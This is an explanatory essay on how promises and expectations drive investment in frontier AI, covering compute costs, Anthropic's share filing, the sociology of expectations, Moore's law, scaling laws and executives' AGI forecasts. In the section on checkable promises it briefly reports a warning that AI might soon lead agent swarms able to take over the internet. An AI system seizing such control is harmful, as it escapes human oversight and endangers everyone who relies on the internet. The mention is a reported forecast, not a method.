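# Promissory narratives and investment pressure in frontier AI development

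## Background: why promises matter to the financing of AI

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and do office work. Building these models costs a great deal of money well before it brings any in, so funders have to judge a product that does not exist yet. They rely heavily on promissory narratives, which are public stories about what a technology will do that call for money, effort or permission now. A forecast that AI will soon do most office work is a promissory narrative when a company presents it to investors or to an official deciding on a power line, but not when it appears in a novel.

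### Why the money comes first

A model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, software repeatedly adjusts them until the model predicts text and other data well. This takes compute, meaning processing capacity, mainly from specialised chips in data centres. The company cannot sell the model until it has finished training and testing it. Compute costs continue after release because every answer uses some, but by then customers are paying.

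Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an unusually clear view of this when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, a Fortune report by Kahn (2026) with Sebastian Herrera, draws its figures from the filing. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. About 80% of the two combined therefore went towards things customers could not yet buy.

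Anthropic still earned $16.28 billion in revenue over the same six months, and the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its cash flow for the period at positive $3.9 billion. A frontier company can now pay for a good part of its research out of sales, which few observers would have assumed a few years ago. But each new model still needs its compute before it can bring in revenue, and Kahn notes that Anthropic has committed to buying compute well ahead of the demand it expects.

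Data centres lengthen the wait. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI computing, puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Timelines vary by site and by what is counted. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the usual figure as one to two years, or one to three for very large sites, though xAI finished its Colossus supercomputer in 122 days and Meta's Hyperion looked likely to need four or five years. For gigawatt-scale projects under way at the start of 2026, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives Epoch AI's range as just over a year to about 3.6 years.

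*How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that builders can put up the shell of a data centre in 18 to 24 months in most US markets, but that the average wait for power across the country is four years, a figure from the property firm JLL.

If a company wants another gigawatt of capacity in 2029, someone has to choose the site, order the equipment and raise something like $44 billion in 2026 or 2027. The revenue to repay that money would come from models that nobody has trained yet and customers who have not signed contracts. Lenders and shareholders therefore have to rely on the company's story about the future and whatever evidence it can offer.

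### Who takes part

The companies that train the models make most of the promises. *The Compulsory Imaginary*, a 2026 study of essays about artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most kinds of mental work), describes their position with a borrowed term, "vanguard vision." It uses the term to mean that the people closest to a technology's development claim the authority to define which futures are possible and which are desirable. Outsiders find this authority hard to contest because they have not seen the next model.

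Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own data centres and rent out the capacity. Chip companies such as Nvidia sell the hardware inside them. The roles overlap a good deal. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic in training frontier models and also supplies it with compute. One class of Anthropic's shares belongs primarily to "strategic business partners", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A supplier that holds its customer's shares has two reasons to want investors to believe the customer's promises, because that belief can increase both the supplier's sales and the value of its shares.

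Investors range from venture funds to the ordinary shareholders Anthropic sought to reach with its October 2026 filing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed and still had $131 billion of it. Investors are at first the audience for a promise. Once they own shares, they gain when other people believe it too, and some start to repeat it.

Governments fund research, buy AI services, grant permits and write the rules. In some fields they make the promises, and in others they receive them. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, a background paper for a research workshop, observed that governments may produce the expectations in some areas of cleaner technology and try to draw engineers in, while elsewhere technologists try to persuade officials. An AI company that asks for faster permits is likewise trying to persuade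 officials.

An official or fund manager who cannot judge a technology's prospects can buy a judgement from a consultancy or market analyst. In *The business of expectations*, Pollock and Williams (2010) studied the firms that produce and sell this kind of knowledge, which they call promissory organizations. Nonprofits such as Epoch AI do related work, though they mix forecasts with measurements that others can check against satellite images and permits.

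### A sociology of expectations

Most research on how such promises work is not about AI. An early landmark is Van Lente's (1993) Dutch doctoral thesis, *Promising technology*, which followed promises at three levels: a research project at the chemical company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race for high-definition television. At Akzo, expectations shaped what the researchers worked on and protected the project. Van Lente's central claim was that promises turn into requirements, so that people have to deliver what began as a hope about a technology.

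In 2002 scholars from innovation studies, economics and sociology set up the Expectations Network to study how people make promises and enlist others, and how some expectations end up built into science and technology while others do not. According to the network's *About the network*, new fields such as stem cells and nanotechnology rely on visionary claims, and as a field matures the early hype often turns out to have far exceeded the results. Four leading scholars of expectations later wrote an editorial that became the standard reference on the subject, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). It defines expectations as "real time representations of future technological situations and capabilities".

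In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) urged researchers to move from "looking into the future to looking at the future". A forecaster looks into the future and asks whether AI will be doing most office work by 2030. A sociologist of expectations looks at that forecast and asks who repeats it now, which budgets depend on it and whose plans it disrupts. Brown and Michael studied the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people. They interviewed researchers, policy makers and clinicians, ran focus groups with members of the public, and compared what people had once expected of the field with what they expected later.

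They also wrote that promises matter most before anyone has shown a product's practical value, when investment has to continue regardless. Much of biotechnology was in that state. Frontier AI companies are in it with respect to their next models, but they also sell current ones at scale, which gives investors evidence that backers of animal organ transplants did not have. The methods and concepts from this work therefore apply to AI better than its conclusions do.

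### Four terms

A collective expectation is a belief about a technology's future that many actors know is widely held and adjust to, whether or not they share it. For example, a fund manager who privately doubts that AI will transform office work might still buy AI shares because others expect it to. In *The Future as Practice*, Alvial-Palavicino (2015) adds that such beliefs gradually come to seem self-evident, so people stop asking for a justification.

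A statement about the future is performative when it helps to bring about, or to prevent, what it describes. The textbook case is Moore's law, which forecast that computing power would keep rising while its cost fell. It came true in large part because the chip industry organised itself around it. An association of manufacturers and researchers issued yearly forecasts, and companies planned to meet them. Alvial-Palavicino treats this as an extreme case. Most expectations never come true, though they still affect their field, and scholars can usually trace the effect only in hindsight. This is a reason to be cautious about any claim that AI forecasts are now self-fulfilling.

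Technology push is innovation driven by new technical possibilities and the money spent on supplying them. Demand pull is innovation driven by what buyers want and will pay for. Building a data centre because engineers think a larger model will be able to do something new is push, while building it because paying customers are already waiting for capacity is pull. In practice, most projects involve some of both. The demand that ultimately matters is final demand, the spending of people and organisations that use AI. It excludes what AI companies and data-centre builders buy from one another.

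### Sincere, accurate, effective

Arguments over whether AI is "hype" tend to go wrong because the word covers three separate questions: whether the people making a promise believe it, whether the promise is accurate, and what effects the promise has before its accuracy is known.

Sincerity depends on what the speaker believes, and the evidence for it comes from private conduct, such as internal memos or what executives do with their own shares. Sincerity is of limited use to an investor, because scientists who have spent ten years on a project can believe in it completely and still be mistaken.

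Whether a promise proves accurate depends on later events. Outsiders can check some claims fairly soon, such as a revenue target for a named year, while others stay open for a decade. A promise can also be only partly right. A company may be correct about what its models will be able to do but badly wrong about the date, or about which firm will make the profit.

The effects of promises first appear in contracts, hiring and legislation. Konrad and Böhle (2019), in *Socio-technical futures and the governance of innovation processes*, list the main effects researchers have found: visions of the future mobilise people, make their projects look legitimate, give guidance and help different groups coordinate. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) is more critical, arguing that hype shortens people's time horizons, presses them to act before the opportunity vanishes, and always benefits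 some while harming others.

These questions need separate answers, because even an accurate promise can distort investment. If four companies correctly forecast that the market will need ten gigawatts of compute in 2030, and each builds five because it expects to win half the market, they will have twenty gigawatts between them and half will stand idle. The excess arises because each company acts on the forecast without accounting for what the others will build.

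Borup and Konrad described the promises attached to nanotechnology as "golden" and revolutionary. The term also grouped existing work in physics, chemistry and biochemistry and partly aligned it. Researchers could gain funding and colleagues from this grouping whether or not the promises came true, although some scientists complained that the label limited them.

A promise can become more accurate by attracting the money and engineers needed to carry it out. A critic can therefore be right to call a promise baseless when a company makes it, even if the promise is well founded five years later.

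### From promise to credibility

The financing of frontier AI starts with a promise. When enough people accept it, the promise becomes an obligation for the company that made it and for its rivals, a process known as the promise–requirement cycle. Meeting the obligation takes money, much of it tied up in compute commitments, which are contracts binding an AI company to pay for compute over several years. Recovering that money depends on final demand. Rivals under the same obligation have a motive for racing, which means speeding up development because someone else may get there first.

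A company that is racing its competitors and has large bills falling due may be tempted to cut corners on safety, with less testing, protection or disclosure than it has promised or would otherwise choose. Most frontier companies publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them, so outsiders can hold them to it. None of this is inevitable, since investors can refuse, customers can arrive faster than the sceptics predicted, and a company can delay a release.

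Investors and officials judge the credibility of a new promise partly by what became of earlier ones. Brown and Michael found that failed expectations in biotechnology had in some cases severely damaged the reputations of professions, institutions and the industry.

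## How a shared promise becomes an obligation

A broken promise damages a reputation only if someone was relying on it. Van Lente's thesis on the promise–requirement cycle explains how people come to rely on what began as a loose hope. Borup and Konrad describe the starting point as a diffuse picture of a possible world. Sponsors and researchers then work out which functions the technology would need, and those functions come to define budgets and projects.

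### The cycle, step by step

The spread of hybrid corn in France after the Second World War is a good example because the state wrote its targets down. Joly and Le Renard (2021) reconstructed the case in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises*. Hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines, yields more than ordinary seed, but farmers have to buy it again each year.

The cycle starts with a broad promise. Farm leaders, plant breeders and civil servants argued that hybrid corn would modernise a farming sector that lagged badly behind America's. In December 1949 Louis Bidau, president of the corn growers' association, called hybrids the best way to improve a crop essential to small farms. Such a promise is very hard to break because it has no date or quantity.

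A sponsor then has to accept the promise. Joly and Le Renard argue that this takes both legitimacy and credibility. A promise is legitimate when the technology looks like the answer to a problem people already think important, and credible when experience gives some reason to believe it. Claiming both is awkward, because the more radically new promoters say a technology is, the less experience they can cite. The French promoters could at least cite American experience. Experts had toured American farms, and the UN's food agency supported field trials of American hybrids in France.

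Once a promise is accepted, the work enters a protected space, a period in which it has funding and does not yet have to make money. In postwar France, for example, Marshall Plan money paid for imports of American seed. With the agriculture ministry's backing, the growers' association organised seed production at home, while the national agronomic institute, INRA, started breeding its own varieties.

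Next, someone breaks the promise into specifications. The French government planned to raise the area under corn from 300,000 to 372,000 hectares between 1948 and 1952, and the yield from 15 to 20 quintals (of 100 kilograms) per hectare. Together, these increases would have raised the harvest by about 65%. Once a ministry adopts targets like these, the hope becomes a requirement that it can fail to meet. A national average of 18 quintals in 1952 would have been well above the 1948 average but would still have fallen short of the plan.

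Results then become the basis for a new promise. By the late 1950s INRA had bred high-yielding varieties suited to French soils and climate, and these gradually replaced the American ones. Promoters had first promised to catch up with American seed, and they could now promise to do without it.

Real cases are less orderly than this sequence. Bidau gave the speech a year into the period the targets covered. Borup and Konrad note that the gap between the technology and the promise may shrink over repeated cycles, but not always. They contrast this with consumer goods, where the wait between a seller's promise and delivery is usually short.

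Van Lente studied several levels, from the single project to the wider culture, and each can provide arguments for the others. A laboratory manager cites the national programme to defend a project, while the ministry cites the laboratory to defend the programme. According to Joly and Le Renard's summary of the theory, the promise gains momentum when this feedback is positive.

### Membrane technology: a field without a breakthrough

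*The Rise of Membrane Technology*, a 1998 article by van Lente and the sociologist Arie Rip, examines a much looser case than hybrid corn, which was a single product supported by field trials.

A membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and holds others back. Engineers use membranes to take salt out of seawater, filter large molecules out of liquids, clean the blood of patients with kidney failure and separate gases. These techniques had different histories and customers, and people working on one had little reason to see the others as colleagues. During the 1970s and 1980s they increasingly spoke of "membrane technology" as a single field with a great future. Van Lente and Rip found that an umbrella label, rather than a breakthrough, had brought the techniques together, and that the promise was attached to that label.

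*Chemical Abstracts*, the standard index of the chemical literature, had 4.3 times as many entries on synthetic membranes in 1982–86 as in 1967–71. Entries on all topics rose only 1.77 times, so membranes' share of the literature rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level, which chemistry's general expansion cannot explain. The counts are weaker evidence about causes. If chemists who once filed papers under desalination later filed them under membranes, the count would rise without any extra research. Demand for cheaper ways to separate substances could also have drawn people in, whatever the field was called.

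The argument rests mainly on how people used the label "membrane technology". Van Lente and Rip describe two processes. One is mutual positioning, in which anyone who speaks about the field also places themselves and others in relation to it. A professor who says that the country is falling behind in membrane technology casts the ministry as the body that should act, some foreign laboratories as leaders and the professor's own group as part of the remedy. The ministry can disagree, but it now has to answer. A company with a filter business can find that customers and competitors regard it as a membrane company and expect it to have a membrane strategy.

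The other process is agenda building. People who accept the promise start listing what stands in its way. In membrane research, for instance, reducing clogging becomes a recognised task, and a funder can ask every applicant how their project will help. The agenda gives people a reason to work on the same problems without being told to. It also defines what counts as progress. A group that ignores the list may be doing good chemistry, but it will struggle to explain to a funder why its work matters to the field.

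Through these processes, a way of talking about membrane technology became a field with its own specialists, programmes and budgets. Van Lente and Rip's subtitle, *From Rhetorics to Social Reality*, refers to this change. Their account explains why the field emerged, but it does not settle whether the membranes performed as well as their promoters had hoped.

### Moore's law as a coordinating forecast

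Historians broadly accept that the chip industry organised itself to meet Moore's law, but they disagree about when this began and how much the forecast itself contributed.

*Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) showed that the original forecast was an argument about cost. Gordon Moore, who cofounded the chipmakers Fairchild and Intel, observed in 1965 that processing a silicon wafer costs roughly the same however many components it holds, so packing in more makes each one cheaper. Past a certain density, though, random defects ruin too many chips and the cost per component rises again. The cheapest density increases as manufacturing improves. Moore plotted it over a few years, using five data points, and saw it doubling every year. At that rate, a chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975, and the forecast proved quite accurate.

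In 1975, however, Moore changed the doubling time to about two years. He did so partly because he expected a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, to be so dense that designers would have little left to gain from clever layouts. These memories then failed because natural background radiation disturbed them. Moore had the new slope right, but growth slowed several years sooner than he forecast. In 1977 Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, reprinted the graph in *Science* without explaining that it left out chips from 1965 to 1968, when no product had come close to the technical limit. Because of this omission, readers saw an unbroken trend. Mollick concludes that some of the law's famous accuracy came from revision and selective memory.

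From the late 1970s the pace became steady. Mollick plotted 43 memory chips from five generations and found that density doubled about every 26 months, a curve that accounted for 76% of the variation. Mollick attributes the steady pace to competition from Japan.

Between 1976 and 1979 Japan's trade ministry brought five electronics companies together in a research programme and paid 40% of its cost, about a quarter of a billion dollars. In van Lente's terms, the programme was a protected space with a clear specification, which was to catch up in memory chips. When the industry moved to 64-kilobit chips, most American manufacturers tried to introduce techniques that would also serve the next generation, and ran into delays. The Japanese companies upgraded their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept pace only by redesigning their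 chips at enormous cost.

Mollick argues that in earlier years the American delays would have postponed the whole generation of chips and slowed the industry's progress. Now a company that launched late found that its rivals had already scaled up production and cut their prices. Moving too fast was also dangerous, because an ambitious design could delay the launch. Companies had to keep to the industry's pace whatever they thought of Moore's forecast. Mollick could not establish exactly when people began to identify that pace with Moore's law, but the two were closely linked by the mid-1980s.

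Accounts of Moore's intentions differ. Moore told Mollick of the 1975 talk, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore deliberately designed the law as a tool to drive innovation, sell chips and beat other firms. Intel could keep to the law only if other companies developed the materials and manufacturing equipment, so Moore and close associates promoted it throughout the industry. They also established national and later international roadmaps, which set the direction and timing of improvements for everyone. Lécuyer drew on archives that included Moore's papers, whereas Mollick's interview took place thirty years after the event and is not strong evidence of what Moore intended. But the accounts are compatible if few people planned around the forecast in 1975 and many did once the roadmaps existed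 in the 1990s. Moore himself later described the law as "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

Meeting the shared expectation also depended on physics. For decades manufacturers could keep shrinking the same basic silicon transistor and get a cheaper product each time. Khan (2017), in *Scaling Moore's Wall*, traces what happened when that became difficult. From the early 2000s the industry ran into limits in its materials, and it created the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, funded by companies and government, to look for a different kind of switch. Nobody had found a successor by the time Khan finished the study in 2017, although the industry had long practice in planning together and strong commercial reasons to succeed. Its shared expectation had set the pace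 of improvement while physics allowed it, but the same kind of effort could not produce a new technology on demand. A search of about a dozen years does not prove that no successor exists, but it does show the limits of coordination.

### Scaling laws as targets

The closest relative of Moore's curve in AI is the scaling law, a regularity linking a model's performance to its size and the compute and data used to train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early version in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and measured the loss, a number that is lower when a model predicts text better. Loss fell smoothly as compute rose and, with model size and data in balance, was proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. Under that fit, ten times the compute cuts the loss by roughly 11%, and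 halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

A smooth relationship between compute and performance is very useful to a developer seeking funding. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute. Engineers could therefore give a sponsor a specification before the expensive training began. If the large model then missed the predicted loss, both sides would know that something had gone wrong.

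The specification can also be mistaken. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reported that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Their 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model outperformed the company's 280-billion-parameter Gopher using about the same compute. Companies had been competing on model size, which made less sense as a target after this result, though compute remained one.

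A scaling law relates a model's loss to the compute used to train it, whether a company uses that compute this year or in ten years. Forecasting when a certain model will arrive therefore also requires an assumption about how fast compute will grow, which depends largely on what companies and their funders decide to spend. Their expectations can increase that spending, but they don't change how loss falls with compute. Critics who call AI progress merely self-fulfilling tend to overlook this relation between compute and loss, and enthusiasts who present forecast dates as mathematical results leave out the spending decisions.

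Suppliers help to set the dates. In March 2025 Nvidia laid out its planned chip generations through 2028, so a frontier company can work out what hardware its rivals will be able to buy, and when. Evaluators contribute trend lines for capability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured the length of software tasks that models could complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. Its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster towards the end of the period. METR presented the trend as a measurement, but others can use it as a schedule. A new model that beats everything from the previous year may then disappoint because it falls below the trend line, just as an 18-quintal harvest would have disappointed when judged against the French ministry's yield target.

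Frontier AI has no equivalent of the chip industry's joint roadmap. Companies position themselves by watching one another's releases, test scores and building sites, which outsiders such as Epoch AI also track. Chipmakers used their roadmaps partly to tell equipment suppliers what to develop, so that the whole industry could advance together. An AI company mostly learns from a rival's plans how much it will need to keep up. The obligation may grow faster than it did in chips because nobody sets a pace that all the companies can afford.

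The requirement also differs from the promise. Scaling laws predict loss, while the public promise is of useful work, and company leaders promise much more in their essays. Lower loss has come with striking new abilities, but no equation in these papers predicts which abilities will appear or what customers will pay for them.

### Why a doubter still has to act

Suppose an executive at a frontier company doubts that the next tenfold increase in compute will produce a model worth its cost. Waiting for evidence would be sensible if capacity were available on request. But construction and power take so long to secure that competitors who ordered early will already hold the sites, chips and grid connections when the evidence arrives. The executive has to decide while still in doubt, and ordering some capacity keeps open the option of training the larger model.

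Suppliers face similar pressure. A chip equipment maker might have thought a roadmap's next date unrealistic, and been right that the industry as a whole would miss it. But if its customers were planning for that date and a competitor had a machine ready, it could still have lost sales by waiting. Memory makers around 1980 had even less room to act on such doubts, because prices fell on schedule whether or not a particular company believed in the schedule.

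Once a promise is widely accepted, the burden of explanation also shifts from those who want to spend to those who do not. An AI company that skips a generation of scaling may have a good technical reason, but investors, customers and its own researchers cannot easily check it, and may suspect that the company lacks the money or the skill. A company can avoid having to explain itself by announcing a large training run.

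A company that doubts the promise can order less capacity, rent it for shorter periods, specialise in smaller models or leave the frontier altogether. The obligation falls on those that want to keep competing. Because sceptics who act on their doubts drop out, opinion looks more unanimous among the remaining competitors than it really is. How strongly each company's choices put pressure on its rivals depends on payoffs that researchers try to specify in game models of racing.

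### When promises fail, and whether the theory can

A shared promise can still fail because of physical limits, as it did with charge-coupled memories and has so far with a replacement for the silicon transistor. Shared expectations of failure can also be wrong. Chip companies expected the standard method of etching circuits with light to stop working by the mid-1980s, and some spent heavily on alternatives. Engineers kept improving the old method, and the industry was still using it when Mollick wrote two decades later. Khan documents a history of experts predicting limits to chip progress that did not appear. If shared beliefs simply produced what they described, these warnings should have slowed the industry down.

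A promise can also fail because it alarms people. Joly and Le Renard point out that a claim of radical novelty worries anyone whose livelihood, health or surroundings the technology might affect. When a company tells investors that AI will soon do most office work, it also gives office workers a reason to resist.

The theory explains all of these outcomes too easily. If a promise comes true, the explanation is that the cycle turned it into work that people carried out. If it collapses, Borup and Konrad describe a hype–disappointment cycle, in which expectations burst like a bubble and may later grow again with the same or new content. No single success or failure could count against the theory, so it is almost no use for predicting which technologies will work.

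The claim that accepted promises create obligations can be tested. If it is right, people who miss the resulting targets should lose funding, staff or standing, and doubters exposed to the same audience should behave much like believers. Moore's law casts doubt on the strongest version, in which belief alone creates the obligation. The forecast had been in print since 1965 and in popular magazines since 1977, yet Mollick's evidence suggests that American manufacturers would have delayed the 64-kilobit generation of memory chips if Japanese companies had not been ready to take their customers. Shared products and production methods arrived in the same years, so the effect of competition cannot be fully separated from theirs. Still, the case suggests that a forecast binds companies when a rival would gain if they missed it.

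If a frontier AI company skipped a generation of scaling and kept its customers, researchers and access to capital, that would be evidence that the obligation is weaker than the theory implies. So would companies cutting their compute orders as soon as sales disappointed, while capability trends were still rising. The strongest test would come if extra compute stopped lowering loss. Companies that then stopped building at once would show that their promises had been following the evidence, whereas continuing for years because rivals had not stopped would show that the shared promise had become an obligation.

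## What frontier AI companies promise, and to whom

Frontier AI companies make more specific promises to some audiences than to others, and a specific promise commits a company more than a vague one. In essays for the general public, their chief executives describe a new stage of civilisation. With officials, they talk more about national strength. The backers of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre programme that President Trump endorsed, justified it partly by the need to stay competitive in AI. People who buy shares on a stock exchange receive a prospectus, which must describe the company's business and risks, and the company can be sued over errors or omissions in it.

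### Two essays addressed to everyone

In September 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a short essay, *The Intelligence Age*, on his personal website. A few weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long. Neither essay announced a product or a research result. Emilio Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* compares the two closely.

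Barkett reads both essays as attempts to build a sociotechnical imaginary. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who developed the concept, define such imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". They had governments in mind, such as South Korea's, which built a vision of national development around nuclear power. A vanguard vision is held only by the small group closest to a technology, and becomes an imaginary if institutions and the wider public take it up. Barkett finds that the essays share four rhetorical moves.

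In the self-exemption move, a writer rejects the role of prophet and then makes prophecies. Amodei says he avoided the subject of AI's benefits partly because he feared sounding like a propagandist, and he criticises AI leaders who talk like a "prophet leading their people to salvation". He then forecasts a doubling of the human lifespan, cures for most mental illness and a lasting worldwide victory for liberal democracy.

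Teleological naturalisation means presenting the result of particular people's decisions as the next step in history. Altman describes a progression from the Stone Age through farming and industry to an Intelligence Age, and sums up decades of disputed research and heavy investment as "deep learning worked". Amodei argues that AI would bring humanity sooner to where it "was already headed".

In a qualified acknowledgement, a writer admits a risk but moves on before it can change the conclusion. Altman, for example, raises the loss of jobs, then says that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.

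Implicit indispensability makes a company seem necessary without mentioning its business. Neither writer discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and Amodei names Anthropic only twice. Both use "we" sometimes for humanity and sometimes for the people building AI, without saying when the meaning changes.

The evidence is better for some of these moves than for others. Barkett supports the claim of self-exemption in Altman with a passage admitting that the story will not be entirely positive. That is an ordinary acknowledgement of risk, and Altman does not disown prophecy in it, so the evidence for this move comes from Amodei alone. Amodei's caveats also matter more than Barkett allows. Amodei lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve, including the slowness of the physical world and the need for data, and guesses that AI could speed up biological discovery at least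 tenfold. Amodei remains open to much larger figures, but a reader who thinks experiments are too slow for a tenfold speedup can use the listed limits to dispute the guess.

Barkett studied only two texts, both of the same kind and from the same autumn, and concedes that imitation or shared market pressure may explain part of their similarity. The study also did not examine how readers responded, so it can show what Altman and Amodei attempted but not whether they persuaded anyone. Future research could usefully look for the same moves in essays by executives in other industries. If shipping executives, for example, also present their companies' plans as the inevitable course of history, the pattern is probably not specific to AI.

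Company leaders have since become more specific and more alarming. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI (artificial general intelligence), and that he expected AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to join the workforce soon. A month later, in *Three Observations*, he predicted that the price of many goods would eventually fall dramatically. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, is mainly about AI's dangers. *When AI Builds Itself*, published in June 2026 by the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, reported that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. It recommended that the world preserve "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The blog essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares that same week.

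### What "AGI" covers

Altman's promises depend on the term "AGI", which has no settled meaning. Van Lente and Rip found that the label "membrane technology" had drawn separate techniques into one field, and "AGI" does something similar for AI. According to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, the term dates from 1997, when it marked a contrast with expert systems, which followed hand-written rules in a single narrow area. OpenAI and other companies revived it in the 2010s.

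OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to press reports in 2024, the company and Microsoft had agreed to define it financially, as systems able to generate $100 billion in profits. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields. A system could meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. A company could make $100 billion from a very good coding assistant that didn't outperform scientists or lawyers, and a brilliant scientific system might take years to make money.

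AGI is a loose label, which helps people raise money because each listener can interpret it differently. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has spoken of AGI curing terrible diseases and finding new energy sources. A minister may think of public services, and a fund manager of payroll costs. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces draws on earlier research to argue that broad promises also survive disappointment better than narrow ones. If a new kind of insulin fails, the failure is obvious, but if chatbots turn out to be poor office assistants, a company can point to programming or drug discovery and say it is still on the way to AGI.

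Unlike the membrane label, which grouped techniques that engineers were already using, "AGI" groups products on sale today with a system that, on most definitions, nobody has yet built. The products therefore make the future system seem more credible. Researchers disagree on the technical question of whether that credibility is justified. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved greatly since then, and a survey cannot settle the question while its respondents mean different things by "AGI".

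An inspiring description of AGI was too vague for OpenAI and Microsoft when money depended on the term, so they defined it with a number. Any law or contract that took effect when AGI arrived would also need a more precise definition.

### Which promises anyone can check

Belsunces argues that AGI is a case of "deep hype", meaning promises of civilisational change set so far in the future that nobody can verify them now. Ordinary hype ends in disappointment when the product arrives or fails to arrive. With deep hype, the date when the promises could be tested keeps moving further away, so attention and investment can continue.

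Hassabis has talked about colonising the galaxy, and Altman about an abundance that would make goods cheap, without giving a date or measure that would show whether the promise had been broken. But Belsunces also collected forecasts with dates, and several of those dates are close.

| Who and when | Forecast | How far anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind cofounder, 2011 | 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | A single even-odds forecast survives either outcome |
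| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | Two thousand days end in March 2030 and three thousand in December 2032, but "a few" is elastic |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI as early as 2026, or much later | Only the earliest date is fixed |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents soon at work in companies | Sales and use of agents give an answer within a year or two |
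| Hassabis, June 2025 | AGI "will begin to happen in 2030" | The year is clear, but "begin" and "AGI" are not |

So loose wording makes these promises harder to check than their distance in time does. The forecast about agents is easier to test than the others because it concerns something that customers buy, and promises to investors about next year's revenue are easier still. In September 2026 Amodei warned, on a similarly short timescale, that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. That period ends in September 2027, although researchers would have to judge what a model could do without letting it try.

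Belsunces accepts that visible progress in AI makes the larger vision more believable, but treats this added credibility as mostly unearned. Some of it is earned, because a company that has repeatedly forecast its models' abilities correctly gives people a reason to take its next forecast of abilities seriously. That record gives them much less reason to believe in cheap goods for all or the triumph of democracy, which also depend on taxes, laws and wars. At one point Belsunces also calls AGI technically infeasible, which the paper does not establish. If AGI were known to be infeasible, people could reject the promise today, and it would no longer be the uncheckable kind that "deep hype" describes.

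### What investors hear

Anthropic wrote its October 2026 prospectus for investors, who can sue over what it says. In the United States, a company is liable for a materially false or misleading statement in the document that registers its shares, even if the mistake was innocent. Congress has given listed companies some protection for their forecasts, but not for those made in initial public offerings. Essays by executives carry much less legal risk. An investor can sue over an essay for fraud, but must show that the writer meant to deceive or was reckless, and courts usually consider broad optimism too vague to mislead anyone. Executives therefore have a legal reason to make grander promises in essays than in filings.

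Some of the essays' language reappears in the filing. On the cover, Anthropic states that its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for "the long-term benefit of humanity". The phrase has legal force because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against this purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic thus tells investors that it may sometimes put something else ahead of profit. It also tells them that outside shareholders will have little say, because the founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a trust will elect most of the board.

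The most ambitious promise to investors concerns AI research itself. Mowshowitz reads the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. The rest is more ordinary and covers revenue, compute bills and competitors. Barkett wanted settings that would force AI companies to appear as commercial actors with their own interests. The prospectus is such a setting, though its audience is investors.

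The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing drew the most attention. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in it, compared with 15,600 in the risk section of Meta's. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, found that it took up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. But length is a poor measure of how alarmed a company is, because a company can defend itself later by pointing to a danger it listed, which encourages lawyers to list everything. The risk section for Quantinuum, a maker of quantum computers, ran to 50,400 words by Mills's count.

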